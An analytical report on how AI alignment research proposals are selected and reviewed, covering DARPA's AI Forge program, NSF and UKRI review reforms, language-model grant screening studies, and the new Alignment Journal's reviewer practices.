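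DARPA began with a request for information rather than a call for proposals. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) invited only US universities and military academies to respond and gave them three weeks. Each could send only one response of up to eight pages, and a senior official such as the provost had to authorize it. DARPA would not read responses from individual professors.

The questions covered a university's research on the three topics, its ties to defense contractors, its record of getting inventions into use and its ability to sign a subcontract within 30 days. Track record here means more than a list of papers, so a slow legal department might make a university with an excellent interpretability group look worse than one with an average group and faster lawyers.

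The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) gave researchers 250 words to describe their achievements and another 250 for their facilities. A coordination team then decided what to include in the university's response.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses and used them to build a list of interested universities. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each university could again submit only one entry, on one challenge, in the competition that followed. If a university sent several, the program would read only the first that followed the rules.

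So the first people to judge an AI Forge proposal may work for the applicant's own university. Suppose six teams at one university want to enter, and only one works on alignment. If the university chose at random, that team would have a one-in-six chance of going forward, but an administrator who wanted the least risky entry might prefer a security group with a long list of defense contracts. Even a complete list of AI Forge applications would then omit the alignment team's proposal and the university's decision to reject it.

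The limit prevents a few rich universities from flooding the competition. But a university with ten alignment researchers has the same limit as one with none, which is awkward in a field whose specialists are concentrated in a few places.

### From the abstract to Pitch Day

Riverside Research, which describes itself as a national security nonprofit, administers the forum. GovSignals sets out the steps:

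1. Riverside sends a call for proposals to the universities in the forum.
2. Each university may answer with a five-page abstract, along with résumés and other forms, which Riverside forwards to the Governing Council.
3. The council decides which teams will present at Pitch Day, either in person or online.
4. After the pitches, the council picks the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each university.
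5. The winners have 12 months to do the research and then demonstrate their results to the council.

DARPA first mentioned $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, for up to a year. The first round set a limit of $1.5 million, including overhead. The computing power and access to commercial models are additional.

This is a lot of money in a short time. The proposed budget for the goals project was $800,000 over three years, or about $267,000 a year, and even DARPA's lowest figure is nearly three times that rate. A team would have to hire quickly and have something to demonstrate within a year. A robotics or security group with a dozen doctoral students could do that more easily than three people working on a definition.

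The pitch might help an unusual proposal. If a council member asks why the team doesn't just measure accuracy, the researchers can explain immediately, whereas a misunderstanding in a written review may go uncorrected. But by then the council has already eliminated most of the entries that looked weak, based on five pages. Confidence and good slides also help a pitch, though they have little to do with whether a definition of goals is sound.

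Only a project's leader or coleaders may present, and they must be US citizens or permanent residents. A researcher on a work visa can be the team's technical lead but can't present. If the team's best alignment researcher is on a work visa, a colleague who knows the subject less well will have to answer the council's questions.

GovSignals mentions the evaluation criteria, which are in a notice to applicants, but doesn't list them. It is therefore hard to say how the council weighs rigor or feasibility, or whether a weak score on one criterion is enough to reject a proposal. The program's stated preference for high-risk, high-reward work suggests some tolerance for failure, though the final demonstration suggests less.

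GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* lists the first round as closed. The platform's main page shows 129 participating institutions but no active projects, and no list of winners appears to be public. GovSignals promised a schedule for the next round on October 23.

### What the companies bring

DARPA leads the Governing Council and NSF is its coleader, according to slides by the program's manager, Matthew Marge (2026, in *Frontier AI for National Security*). There are also two boards, one of frontier AI companies and one of national security officials. From the slides, it appears that the companies' board helps select projects and the council approves them. GovSignals mentions only the council, and neither source names the people who read the abstracts.

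If company researchers do help choose, the program may have some unusually well-qualified judges. They work with models that academics can't inspect, and they may know which approaches look promising on small models but stop working on large ones.

The same knowledge could frustrate applicants. A company researcher might oppose a proposal because a similar attempt failed inside the company a year earlier, but be unable to say so because the work is confidential, so the university team couldn't reply that its method was different. A reviewer from another university would more often rely on published results, which the applicants can also read.

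The companies also want something from the program. DARPA tells them that the program will raise their standing in national security, let them help shape the methods for verifying future AI systems and give them help from talented university researchers. Marge lists early software and access to new talent among the benefits. Like the companies behind the Alignment Project, these companies might favor research that helps their business over research that exposes problems with their models.

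Two features of the program's design reduce this risk. Several companies take part, and one may be willing to support research that embarrasses another. The program also asks teams to release their results under permissive open-source licenses, so a company gains little exclusive benefit from steering money toward the method it prefers. Neither feature helps when all the companies would rather avoid a problem.

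Riverside has interests too, though its role is mostly administrative. It doesn't pick the winners, but it approves the partners that universities want to bring in. In October 2026, it announced DARPA funding to develop a radar sensor with Oklahoma State University (Riverside Research, 2026). Because it depends partly on DARPA contracts, it has little reason to challenge the agency's choices.

### Safety nonprofits under the two designs

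The rule bars the three researchers behind the goals project from leading an AI Forge proposal, whoever sits on the council and whatever it thinks of their work. Their exclusion therefore doesn't result from an expertise mismatch.

The nonprofit could join as a partner, since universities may bring in consultants and other organizations with Riverside's approval. It would need a professor willing to spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project. The professor would have to persuade the university to choose this project as its only entry, over proposals from every other campus group working on AI or security.

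That route would suit some nonprofits, because the university would supply accountants, lawyers and a track record that the council recognizes. But it would also give the university a say over the research. A professor who has to show results within 12 months may want to drop the search for a definition and test something that already exists.

ARIA's director could fund Capucci and Corfield directly. A US researcher in their position who wanted AI Forge money would first have to find a university to lead the project.

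## Fewer outside reviewers at NSF and machine screening in the UK

Most public research grants in the US and UK go through ordinary peer review rather than programs like AI Forge or Safeguarded AI. Since late 2025, NSF and UKRI have been changing who reads these proposals. Neither agency made the changes for AI safety funding, but the new rules also apply to alignment proposals.

Both agencies are short of reviewers' time. Applications to 12 funders around the world were 57 percent higher on average in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). UKRI's competitive applications have nearly doubled since 2017, and the share that win has fallen from 36 to 19 percent, as Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*.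 Researchers turn down about nine in ten of UKRI's requests for a review, according to Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*

### NSF's new rules

NSF announced its changes in a staff memo, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025). They took effect on December 15, 2025, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, a notice from an association of social science organizations. Four of them affect how NSF judges a research proposal:

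- A full proposal needs at least two reviews instead of three. If outside experts don't supply two, an NSF employee who knows the subject and has no conflict of interest can write one.
- Program officers can recommend an award without a panel discussion if the written reviews support it. They could already reject low-scoring proposals this way, but panelists can no longer ask to discuss those proposals anyway.
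- Most panel summaries should be three to five sentences long.
- Program officers can return a proposal without review if it has all the required parts but too little detail to judge.

NSF gave several reasons for using fewer outside reviewers. A 43-day government shutdown had led it to cancel panels and left it with a backlog of unreviewed proposals. It had lost many staff, and it had to commit as much of its 2026 budget as possible by September 30. It also wanted to reduce the workload of outside reviewers, and said program officers generally know enough to make a recommendation without the usual three reviews.

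McKenzie (2026) reports in *FYI science policy briefs* that some critics say the changes may make NSF worse at picking the best proposals. The Norwegian data on reviewers' disagreement suggest this concern is reasonable, because the implied reliability of an average score falls from about 0.47 with three reviewers to 0.37 with two.

NSF expects staff reviews to be rare, but program officers will need them most where outside experts are hardest to find, as in alignment research. A staff review could help an alignment proposal, but the rules allow one only if somebody at NSF follows the field. Otherwise, the program officer has to keep looking for a reviewer.

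Dropping the panel could help a proposal that divides opinion, because discussion tends to pull scores down. But a specialist would then have no chance to persuade the other reviewers that they have misunderstood the proposal.

The goals project might not reach the reviewers, because a program officer unfamiliar with such work could decide that a plan to look for a definition has too little detail to judge.

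Program officers can now fund conferences and workshops costing up to $200,000 without outside review, although senior officials still have to approve the award. This could directly help a young field like AI safety, since a workshop on how to define an AI system's goals would fit easily within that limit.

### Fewer specialists and fewer objections

With fewer readers, an unusual proposal is less likely to reach a specialist, but it is also less likely to reach someone who objects. Suppose each reviewer of the goals project has a 20 percent chance of being a specialist who champions it, a 30 percent chance of objecting strongly and a 50 percent chance of being lukewarm. The project's chance of an award then depends on how the program officer uses the reviews:

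| The program officer funds the project if | Three reviewers | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody champions it, even if others object | 49% | 36% |
| Somebody champions it and nobody objects | 22% | 24% |
| Nobody objects | 34% | 49% |

How much a project loses when NSF drops the third reviewer depends on whether the program officer knows alignment research. An officer who does can tell a serious objection from a misunderstanding and act on one specialist's advice, so the project loses a lot. An officer who can't tell the difference may treat every objection as fatal, and then losing the third reviewer makes little difference or even helps.

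However, a better chance of an award doesn't necessarily mean a better decision, because the missing third reviewer might have known that the approach had already failed.

### The National Science Board and the White House

Two days after NSF's rules took effect, the National Science Board released the results of a three-year study of merit review. The Board concluded that competition judged by experts is the best way to award funds, and recommended keeping NSF's two criteria but renaming Broader Impacts "Societal Benefits". It also wanted reviewers from a wider range of industries, research institutions and regions.

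Recruiting more reviewers from industry could bring in alignment specialists from AI companies. But NSF now needs fewer reviewers per proposal, so program officers have less reason to look beyond the people they already know.

COSSA also points out that the board wants more detailed reviews, while NSF wants shorter panel summaries. Individual reviews can still be long, but a rejected applicant may not learn which criticisms the panel found decisive, which makes it harder to tell whether a misunderstanding led to the rejection.

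In the board's survey of NSF staff, 61 percent said they gave more weight to Intellectual Merit than to Broader Impacts, and 5 percent said the reverse. Nearly all found it clear how to assess Intellectual Merit, compared with 53 percent for Broader Impacts. This could hurt alignment proposals, because the main argument for them is often that they help prevent severe harm, which belongs mostly under Broader Impacts.

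In July 2026 the White House went much further than NSF. It wants to move billions of dollars away from "slow consensus peer review" and toward individual scientists and AI, according to *White House wants to shift billions of dollars of research funding* (Collins, 2026). Collins warns that this could damage the credibility of American science.

If funders backed people instead of projects, researchers wouldn't have to convince a panel that an odd plan is feasible. But whoever chose the people would probably rely more on track record. An established professor who wanted to move into alignment might benefit, while the three researchers behind the goals project probably wouldn't.

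### The CRANE call

A small cybersecurity competition in the UK showed what can happen when no person reads a proposal. In June 2026, CRANE, an EPSRC-funded network of cybersecurity researchers, offered about £580,000 for pilot projects of up to nine months and £50,000 each (CRANE, 2026).

The topics included protecting AI systems against manipulation and unsafe behavior, and keeping people in meaningful control of them. A university alignment researcher could therefore have applied with a project centered on security. Grants could go only to organizations that EPSRC can normally fund, and researchers based only in industry could not apply.

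CRANE told applicants that it might use AI tools in its initial assessment. It also said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would decide the final ranking. An applicant could reasonably have expected a person to read every proposal.

Instead, an AI tool rejected half of the applications before anyone had read them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported on September 25. After academics protested, CRANE agreed to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page lists the call as closed and names no winners.

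The second review could produce useful evidence if the new reviewers don't know which proposals the tool rejected. CRANE could then publish how many of the rejected proposals the reviewers want to fund, and whether unusual proposals did better with people than with the tool.

The la Caixa Foundation in Barcelona uses AI screening more cautiously. Its system flags weak biomedical proposals, and two experts then check each one. The foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts agree with the flag, according to Sandström and Thelwall.

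In one round, the system flagged 122 of 714 proposals, and the foundation rejected 76 of those, according to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. The human check therefore saved 46 proposals, or 38 percent of those flagged. Most of the 46 probably didn't win funding, since only 34 of the 638 proposals that went on to full review did. CRANE cut half of all applications with no human check, whereas this system flagged about a sixth.

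### UKRI's reforms

CRANE ran its own call, and UKRI's official plans for AI are more modest. On September 10, 2026, UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses grants, starting in October. It aims to at least halve processing times by 2031. Five of the changes affect who reads a proposal or how much influence a reader has.

UKRI will limit applications more often when it expects a large number, which usually means that universities decide which proposals to send. An administrator at the applicant's own university may then be the first to judge an alignment proposal, as with AI Forge. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) reports that a review commissioned by UKRI found anecdotal evidence that universities can be less experienced at this kind of selection and make poorer choices.

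UKRI will also test letting its own staff reject weak applications before outside reviewers see them. This would work like the initial screening at the AI Security Institute, but UKRI's staff cover every academic subject and few are likely to be alignment specialists.

A third change is wider use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. A pilot cut the time from application deadline to decision by 53 to 65 percent, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*.

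Distributed review would supply plenty of specialists in a competition only for alignment research, but it could supply few in a general one. Suppose five of 100 applicants work on alignment, and each proposal goes to five other applicants at random. An alignment proposal would then have only a 19 percent chance of reaching at least one of the other four alignment researchers. UKRI could raise that chance by matching proposals to reviewers, but those specialists would also be the applicant's closest competitors.

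UKRI's programme directors will get more freedom to choose how proposals are assessed, but they won't necessarily be able to choose which ones to fund, as ARIA's programme directors can. A director who understood alignment could ask for specialist reviewers or interviews, while another might choose the fastest method.

UKRI will explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial that compares an AI system's conclusions with the decisions people made. The trial uses past applications, so no current applicant can lose a grant because of it.

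The other three changes have less effect on who reads a proposal, but two could affect the goals project. UKRI will test weighted criteria, which might let high importance make up for low feasibility. It will also make larger and longer awards from its budget for government priorities. That means fewer competitions, and a team of three would struggle to run a very large project.

### How well language models score proposals

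In the largest of the recent tests, six language models scored the sections on each project's aims and methods in 2,267 UKRI applications from 2023 (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*). The study compared the models' rankings with those of the original reviewers, using correlations in which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

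The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with panel members was lower, at 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members.

Thelwall and colleagues also express the result as a choice between two proposals. The model would match the reviewers' preference 57 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

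These figures give a rough idea of what a cut like CRANE's could do. If scores follow a bell curve and a model whose scores have a 0.26 correlation with reviewers' scores rejects half of the applications, it will reject about 35 percent of those that reviewers would have ranked in the top fifth. A lottery would reject 50 percent of them, and a single human reviewer, judged against the average of three others, would reject about 31 percent.

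So the model was only slightly worse than one more human reviewer. But a single human reviewer is also unreliable, and a funder that rejects proposals on a model's score alone gets no second opinion. CRANE's tool may have been better or worse than Gemma.

Using several models may help less than expected, because their scores seem to reflect some shared tendencies that expert reviewers' scores don't. Sandström and Thelwall tested a range of models on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. On average, the models' scores correlated at 0.34 with one another but only 0.22 with the experts' scores.

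Thorne and colleagues instead tested whether a model would detect flaws they planted in six computer science proposals to EPSRC. They made 42 kinds of damaging change, such as inflating the budget, removing a key team member or making the methods vaguer. The model's output mentioned the problem only 21 percent of the time.

The AI was best at detecting a poor fit with the call, catching 41 percent of these flaws, though the researchers had created them by editing the call itself. It was worst at detecting a lack of clarity, catching six of 674 such flaws when it processed the whole proposal at once and 99 of 675 when it went section by section. Reviews by five AI personas, including a cost analyst and a methodological skeptic, were no better overall than a single reading.

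Experienced EPSRC reviewers found most of the model's comments valid, but the comments focused more on compliance, such as data protection rules, than on whether the project deserved public money.

### Proposals unlike past winners

None of these tests reports separate results for unusual proposals, so their lessons for alignment research are indirect.

The risk is clearest for a system like la Caixa's, which was trained on past successful applications. The steering project resembles many past winners, but the goals project resembles almost none, so such a system could give the goals project a low score even if alignment specialists all admired it.

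General-purpose language models don't learn directly from a funder's past winners, but they may still favor familiar work. Thelwall and colleagues report that in the Swedish test, the best model agreed with experts more when it read only the title and summary (0.33) than when it read the full proposal (0.24). This suggests that its scores depend partly on the topic and the applicant's description of it, and less on the details of the plan, which would leave it little basis for scoring a proposal on a new topic.

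Thelwall and colleagues also worry that replacing human experts with AI could make research slower to respond to an emerging challenge, such as a new virus, because humans may be more open to proposals about it. This is an argument, not a finding. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues to argue that human reviewers, like machines, have trouble recognizing exploratory work.

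The goals project's main weakness is a vague plan, and Thorne's model hardly ever detected vagueness. Screening by a model might therefore even improve the project's chances, which would be good for the nonprofit but not for the funder.

Simple software can make similar mistakes. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Chandan G., 2026) tested two ways of finding proposals that matched the priorities of a national call in India. A keyword method did better than a language model, but it found only 79 percent of the matching proposals. A proposal on goal misgeneralization could easily be among those missed if the funder's keywords were "robustness" and "trustworthy AI". At this stage, missing a good proposal is usually worse than passing a bad one, because reviewers can still reject the bad one later.

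The models in the UKRI, Swedish and planted-flaw tests were also small enough for a funder to run on its own computers, which keeps proposals confidential, but they are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A frontier model that could search the literature might draw on more knowledge of alignment than most computer scientists on a general panel have, and could help them check whether the nonprofit's definition repeats one that other researchers have abandoned. That would make it more useful for advising nonspecialists than for screening out proposals. But a funder would have to be careful about using an AI company's model to assess a proposal for research into dangerous behavior in that company's products.

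UKRI's trial on past applications could fill some of the gaps, because UKRI has the rejected proposals that outsiders can't see. But agreement with past decisions is a limited test. If the original reviewers undervalued unusual work, an AI system that perfectly reproduced their decisions would undervalue it too. UKRI could have specialists reread a sample of the most unusual rejected proposals without knowing the original scores, then check whether the AI system or the original reviewers came closer to the specialists' judgment.

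## A journal that recruits reviewers from inside alignment research

UKRI would have to find specialists before it could ask them to reread rejected proposals. *The Alignment Journal*, a new peer-reviewed journal, has to find specialists to review papers. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal on October 22, 2026 that it was open to all submissions. It pays its reviewers, usually names them, and publishes a summary of each successful review. It doesn't award grants, but it will show whether alignment researchers can staff their own peer review.

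### Why the founders wanted a new venue

The managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, think existing venues serve theoretical and conceptual alignment research badly. In their view, traditional journals are slow and often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences rush their reviewers, draw them from a limited pool and put too much weight on short-term gains in AI performance. Online forums are fast, but only the most popular posts get a careful expert reading, and universities don't reward the experts who provide it.

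This complaint resembles the one about grant reviewers, but it is easier to test. Some machine learning conferences reveal which papers they rejected, so an outsider could check whether theoretical alignment papers did worse than others of similar quality. Only people inside a funder can make that comparison for grant proposals.

The journal's scope is narrow. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, a paper's main claim should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The goals project could fit well. The journal also welcomes failed attempts at a formal definition if the paper explains why they failed, so a paper on eight failed definitions of a goal might be publishable. *AuditBench*, the study of planted faults, would probably be rejected without review because the journal declines most benchmark papers.

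A funder that borrowed this journal's reviewers would therefore get mostly theorists. They might judge the goals project well but be poorly suited to reviewing an experiment on language models.

The journal judges papers on correctness, insight and value. A paper has value if even a few people in the field have nothing more useful to read at the moment. A paper that ten people badly need could therefore pass even if everyone else found it dull, whereas if reviewers' scores were averaged, the majority's low scores would count against it.

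### Finding and paying reviewers

The journal posts the abstract of each paper under review on its website, and any researcher can volunteer to review it. Editors check volunteers' expertise as they would any other reviewer's. Authors can suggest reviewers, but the editors plan to invite at most one of the suggested reviewers in most cases.

The organizers are also trying out language models that suggest reviewers. Much of the usual matching software uses citations to determine which topics are related, so it may miss the connection between two groups that study the same problem in different vocabularies and never cite each other. A language model might identify that connection. EPSRC's keyword matching could also miss reviewers who use different terms for the same problem. A funder could try this approach with little risk, since an editor or program officer can ignore a bad suggestion.

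Before the launch, the organizers expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One formula they proposed would pay $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600.

At that price, three reviews of each of the 101 proposals that the UK's Alignment Project shortlisted would have cost about $182,000, or half a percent of its £27 million grant budget. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research, argues in *Evaluation (refereeing)* that payment is fairer to people whose employers give them no credit for reviewing. Many people at safety nonprofits are in that position. But some government employees and foreign students can't accept the money, and payment may put off people who would have reviewed out of goodwill.

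Under the organizers' plan, authors don't know who is reviewing their paper. The reviewers' names normally become public if the journal accepts the paper but stay secret if it doesn't, though authors of a rejected paper can publish their exchange with the reviewers. Reviewers therefore risk embarrassment if they approve a bad paper and very little if they block a good one. This could make them too cautious, which would be a bigger problem for a funder, since funders reject most of the proposals they receive.

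A reviewer also writes a summary of each accepted paper's contribution and weaknesses. The organizers tried this at a 2025 conference, where Rif A. Saurous reviewed Aryeh Brill's mathematical model of how general abilities emerge in AI systems. Saurous wrote in the summary that nothing in the model learns, and that it is unclear which parameter values are realistic. A roboticist on a grant panel could read that in two minutes and know what to ask. If the nonprofit behind the goals project had such a summary for one of its preprints, a panel wouldn't have to either trust its forum posts or ignore them.

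### Progress so far

The journal grew out of *Proceedings of ILIAD*, whose first issue contained nine workshop papers from a 2024 alignment conference. The organizers had said the new journal would take submissions no earlier than April 2026. It began with invited papers and opened to everyone in October.

Around the launch, the Alignment Journal website listed four papers under review. Together they needed nine reviewers and had three, and two of the papers had none. The papers may have only just gone up, and editors often need weeks to recruit reviewers, so this isn't yet evidence of a shortage. If the places are still empty after several months, even though the journal offers to pay reviewers, that would suggest that funders offering less may struggle to recruit the same people.

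### How many specialists a grant round would leave

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, from 2023, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world and 100,000 people working to make machine learning more capable. The alignment field has probably grown since then.

A hypothetical funder receives 40 alignment proposals and wants three specialist reviews of each. The first number in this table comes from a source, and the rest are guesses.

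| Who is left | Assumption | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 2023 estimate | 300 |
| Experienced enough to review | Half of them | 150 |
| Not applying in this round | 60 are on a team that applied | 90 |
| No colleague applying | A third share an employer with an applicant | 60 |
| Willing to review | A third say yes | 20 |

Those 20 people would have to write 120 reviews, or six each. That is possible, but it is a lot of unpaid work.

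The result depends on the rules and on how many people are willing to review. If reviewers could stay on the panel and step out only for their own employer's proposals, as NSF generally allowed until August 2026, 30 people would be available and each would write four reviews. If nine in ten refused, as they do at UKRI, the funder would have six reviewers with 20 reviews each. If the field has tripled since 2023 and the round still attracts 60 applicants, about 87 people would be available and most would write only one or two reviews. The funder might be able to rely on specialists alone, but it would have to relax its rules or pay reviewers.

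Finding the right specialist for a proposal is harder. Perhaps a quarter of the 20 work on theory, so five could review the goals project. If the nonprofit's researchers have co-written papers with two of them, three remain. That estimate may be too low, since *Announcing ILIAD theoretical AI alignment conference* described a mathematically focused event for more than 100 people, though some of them probably came from other fields.

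Small teams make this worse. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 overview, lists groups such as Team Shard, where four to six people studied how training gives an AI system its values. If one of them applied for a grant, a rule against reviewing colleagues would exclude the other three to five, who may be most of the experts on that approach.

### Colleagues judging colleagues

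The strongest objection to specialist review is that reviewers would be judging their friends. In *bla bla bla peer review bla bla bla* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman contrasts peer review with "pal review", in which insiders trade favors. Gelman thinks peer review's layers of anonymity give outsiders a chance and let reviewers turn insiders down, though not always. The Alignment Journal has one less layer of anonymity than some venues, because its reviewers know who wrote each paper. Its organizers think hiding the authors' names is hopeless when nearly every paper is already online.

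In a small pool, reviewers also have a reason to be lenient. If a funder picks three reviewers per proposal at random from 20 people, anyone in the pool whose proposal you reject this year has a 15 percent chance of reviewing yours next year. In a reviewer college of 6,000, like EPSRC's, the chance is 0.05 percent.

Shared donors are another problem. The journal's first-year money came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave extra support. If the same donors also pay an author and a reviewer, then the journal, the author and the reviewer may all hesitate to publish something that makes the donors' favorite approach look hopeless. The conflict rules at NSF and UKRI focus on direct ties between reviewer and applicant, so they might not cover this. The organizers say they want a broad mix of donors and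 are wary of money from AI companies, but at least four of the 15 people on the journal's two boards work for Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

Honest reviewers can still share blind spots, as Ahmed and colleagues' account of the community's closed culture would suggest. Suppose each specialist misses 30 percent of serious flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, three specialists will all miss a given flaw about 3 percent of the time. But if two-thirds of the flaws each one misses are flaws the whole community misses, all three will miss a given flaw about 20 percent of the time, even though each specialist's own miss rate is still 30 percent.

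If an outsider replaces one specialist and misses half of all flaws, whatever their kind, the share of flaws the panel misses falls to about 11 percent, even though the outsider is a worse reviewer than any of the specialists. But the outsider may also raise objections that are wrong, so somebody has to be able to tell which ones to ignore.

The journal has some safeguards against insular reviewing. Its senior editors include Andrew Saxe, who works on theoretical neuroscience, and its advisers include Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist best known for work on quantum computing. It wants reviewers from neighboring fields, and an adviser can act as ombudsman for complaints about the editors. Publishing reviewers' names also lets readers see when the same few people keep approving one another's papers. But everyone on the boards has chosen to join an alignment journal, so the boards are unlikely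 to include a researcher who thinks the whole subject is misguided.

### Whether open discussion works better

Some alignment researchers have long argued that formal review is the wrong model. Wei Dai argued in *Online discussion is better than pre publication peer review* (2017) that every specialist on a forum can see all the work in their field, and only one of them has to recognize a promising idea and draw attention to it. Dai added that critics have to be careful because everybody can see what they write. Forum discussion would help a proposal like the goals project, which might persuade one expert in ten and lose any vote.

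Several commenters disagreed. One said that filtering out cranks takes so much effort that academics had given up. Another had published an article that two anonymous reviewers greatly improved by finding important flaws, and doubted that they would have read it closely without being asked. But one commenter criticized formal review, saying that on its own it encourages only "mutual back-scratching".

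A little evidence supports formal review. *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn't ready* (2016) mentions an experiment in which the accuracy of people's solutions rose from 39 to 78 percent after review. The author calls the experiment contrived, and it compared review with no review, not with a forum. The article also warns that readers would follow whoever was popular. Times Higher Education's *Yes, peer review sucks. But attention-economy hellscapes would be worse* predicts that good papers would be hard to find if journals simply disappeared, and suggests public comments and ratings as part of the solution. The Alignment Forum, where many researchers in the field post, limits membership so that votes come from informed people, but that brings back the problem of insiders judging insiders.

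The most important exchange for funders under Dai's post began with a suggestion that Open Philanthropy could award grants based on discussions on a mailing list. Another commenter replied that online discussion probably works as well as it does partly because no money depends on it. If a comment could cost a colleague $800,000, people might withhold honest criticism or write dishonest criticism. The same commenter preferred to keep several research institutions with different cultures, and not to make academic publication a condition of funding.

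### From papers to proposals

Even if the Alignment Journal succeeds, specialists may not do as well on grant panels. Reviewers of a paper can check the proof or ask for the code, but a proposal describes work that hasn't been done. The definition promised in the goals project doesn't exist yet, for example, so a reviewer has to guess whether its three researchers will find it. A reviewer who knows them can make a better guess but may also favor them. Li's study of NIH found both knowledge and favoritism among reviewers close to an applicant's work.

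Reviewers also seem to agree less about importance than about quality. In *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes*, Krummel (2026) found that quality scores were more consistent across reviewers than impact scores in 162 reviews of scientific manuscripts. Impact should be even harder for a grant panel to judge, because the panel has to predict it before the work is done.

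Grant money also changes reviewers' incentives. An online journal can accept two good papers without rejecting a third, so a reviewer has little to lose by approving a friend's paper. In a grant round with a fixed budget, funding the friend may mean rejecting someone else, perhaps a former student. Favoritism is therefore more harmful in a grant round, but rivals also have more reason to object to it.

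Some of the journal's methods won't transfer to funders. The journal requires authors to post their papers publicly, so strangers can volunteer to review them. Funders keep proposals confidential, so they couldn't advertise the goals project to potential reviewers without the nonprofit's permission.

Funders could still use what the journal publishes. A program officer who knows nobody in alignment could look up who reviewed the accepted papers on a topic, read the reviewers' summaries, and invite those who explained the papers' weaknesses clearly. The organizers also plan to release overall figures on their review process. If these include the share of specialists who accept a paid invitation, funders could use that rate instead of the guess of one in three.
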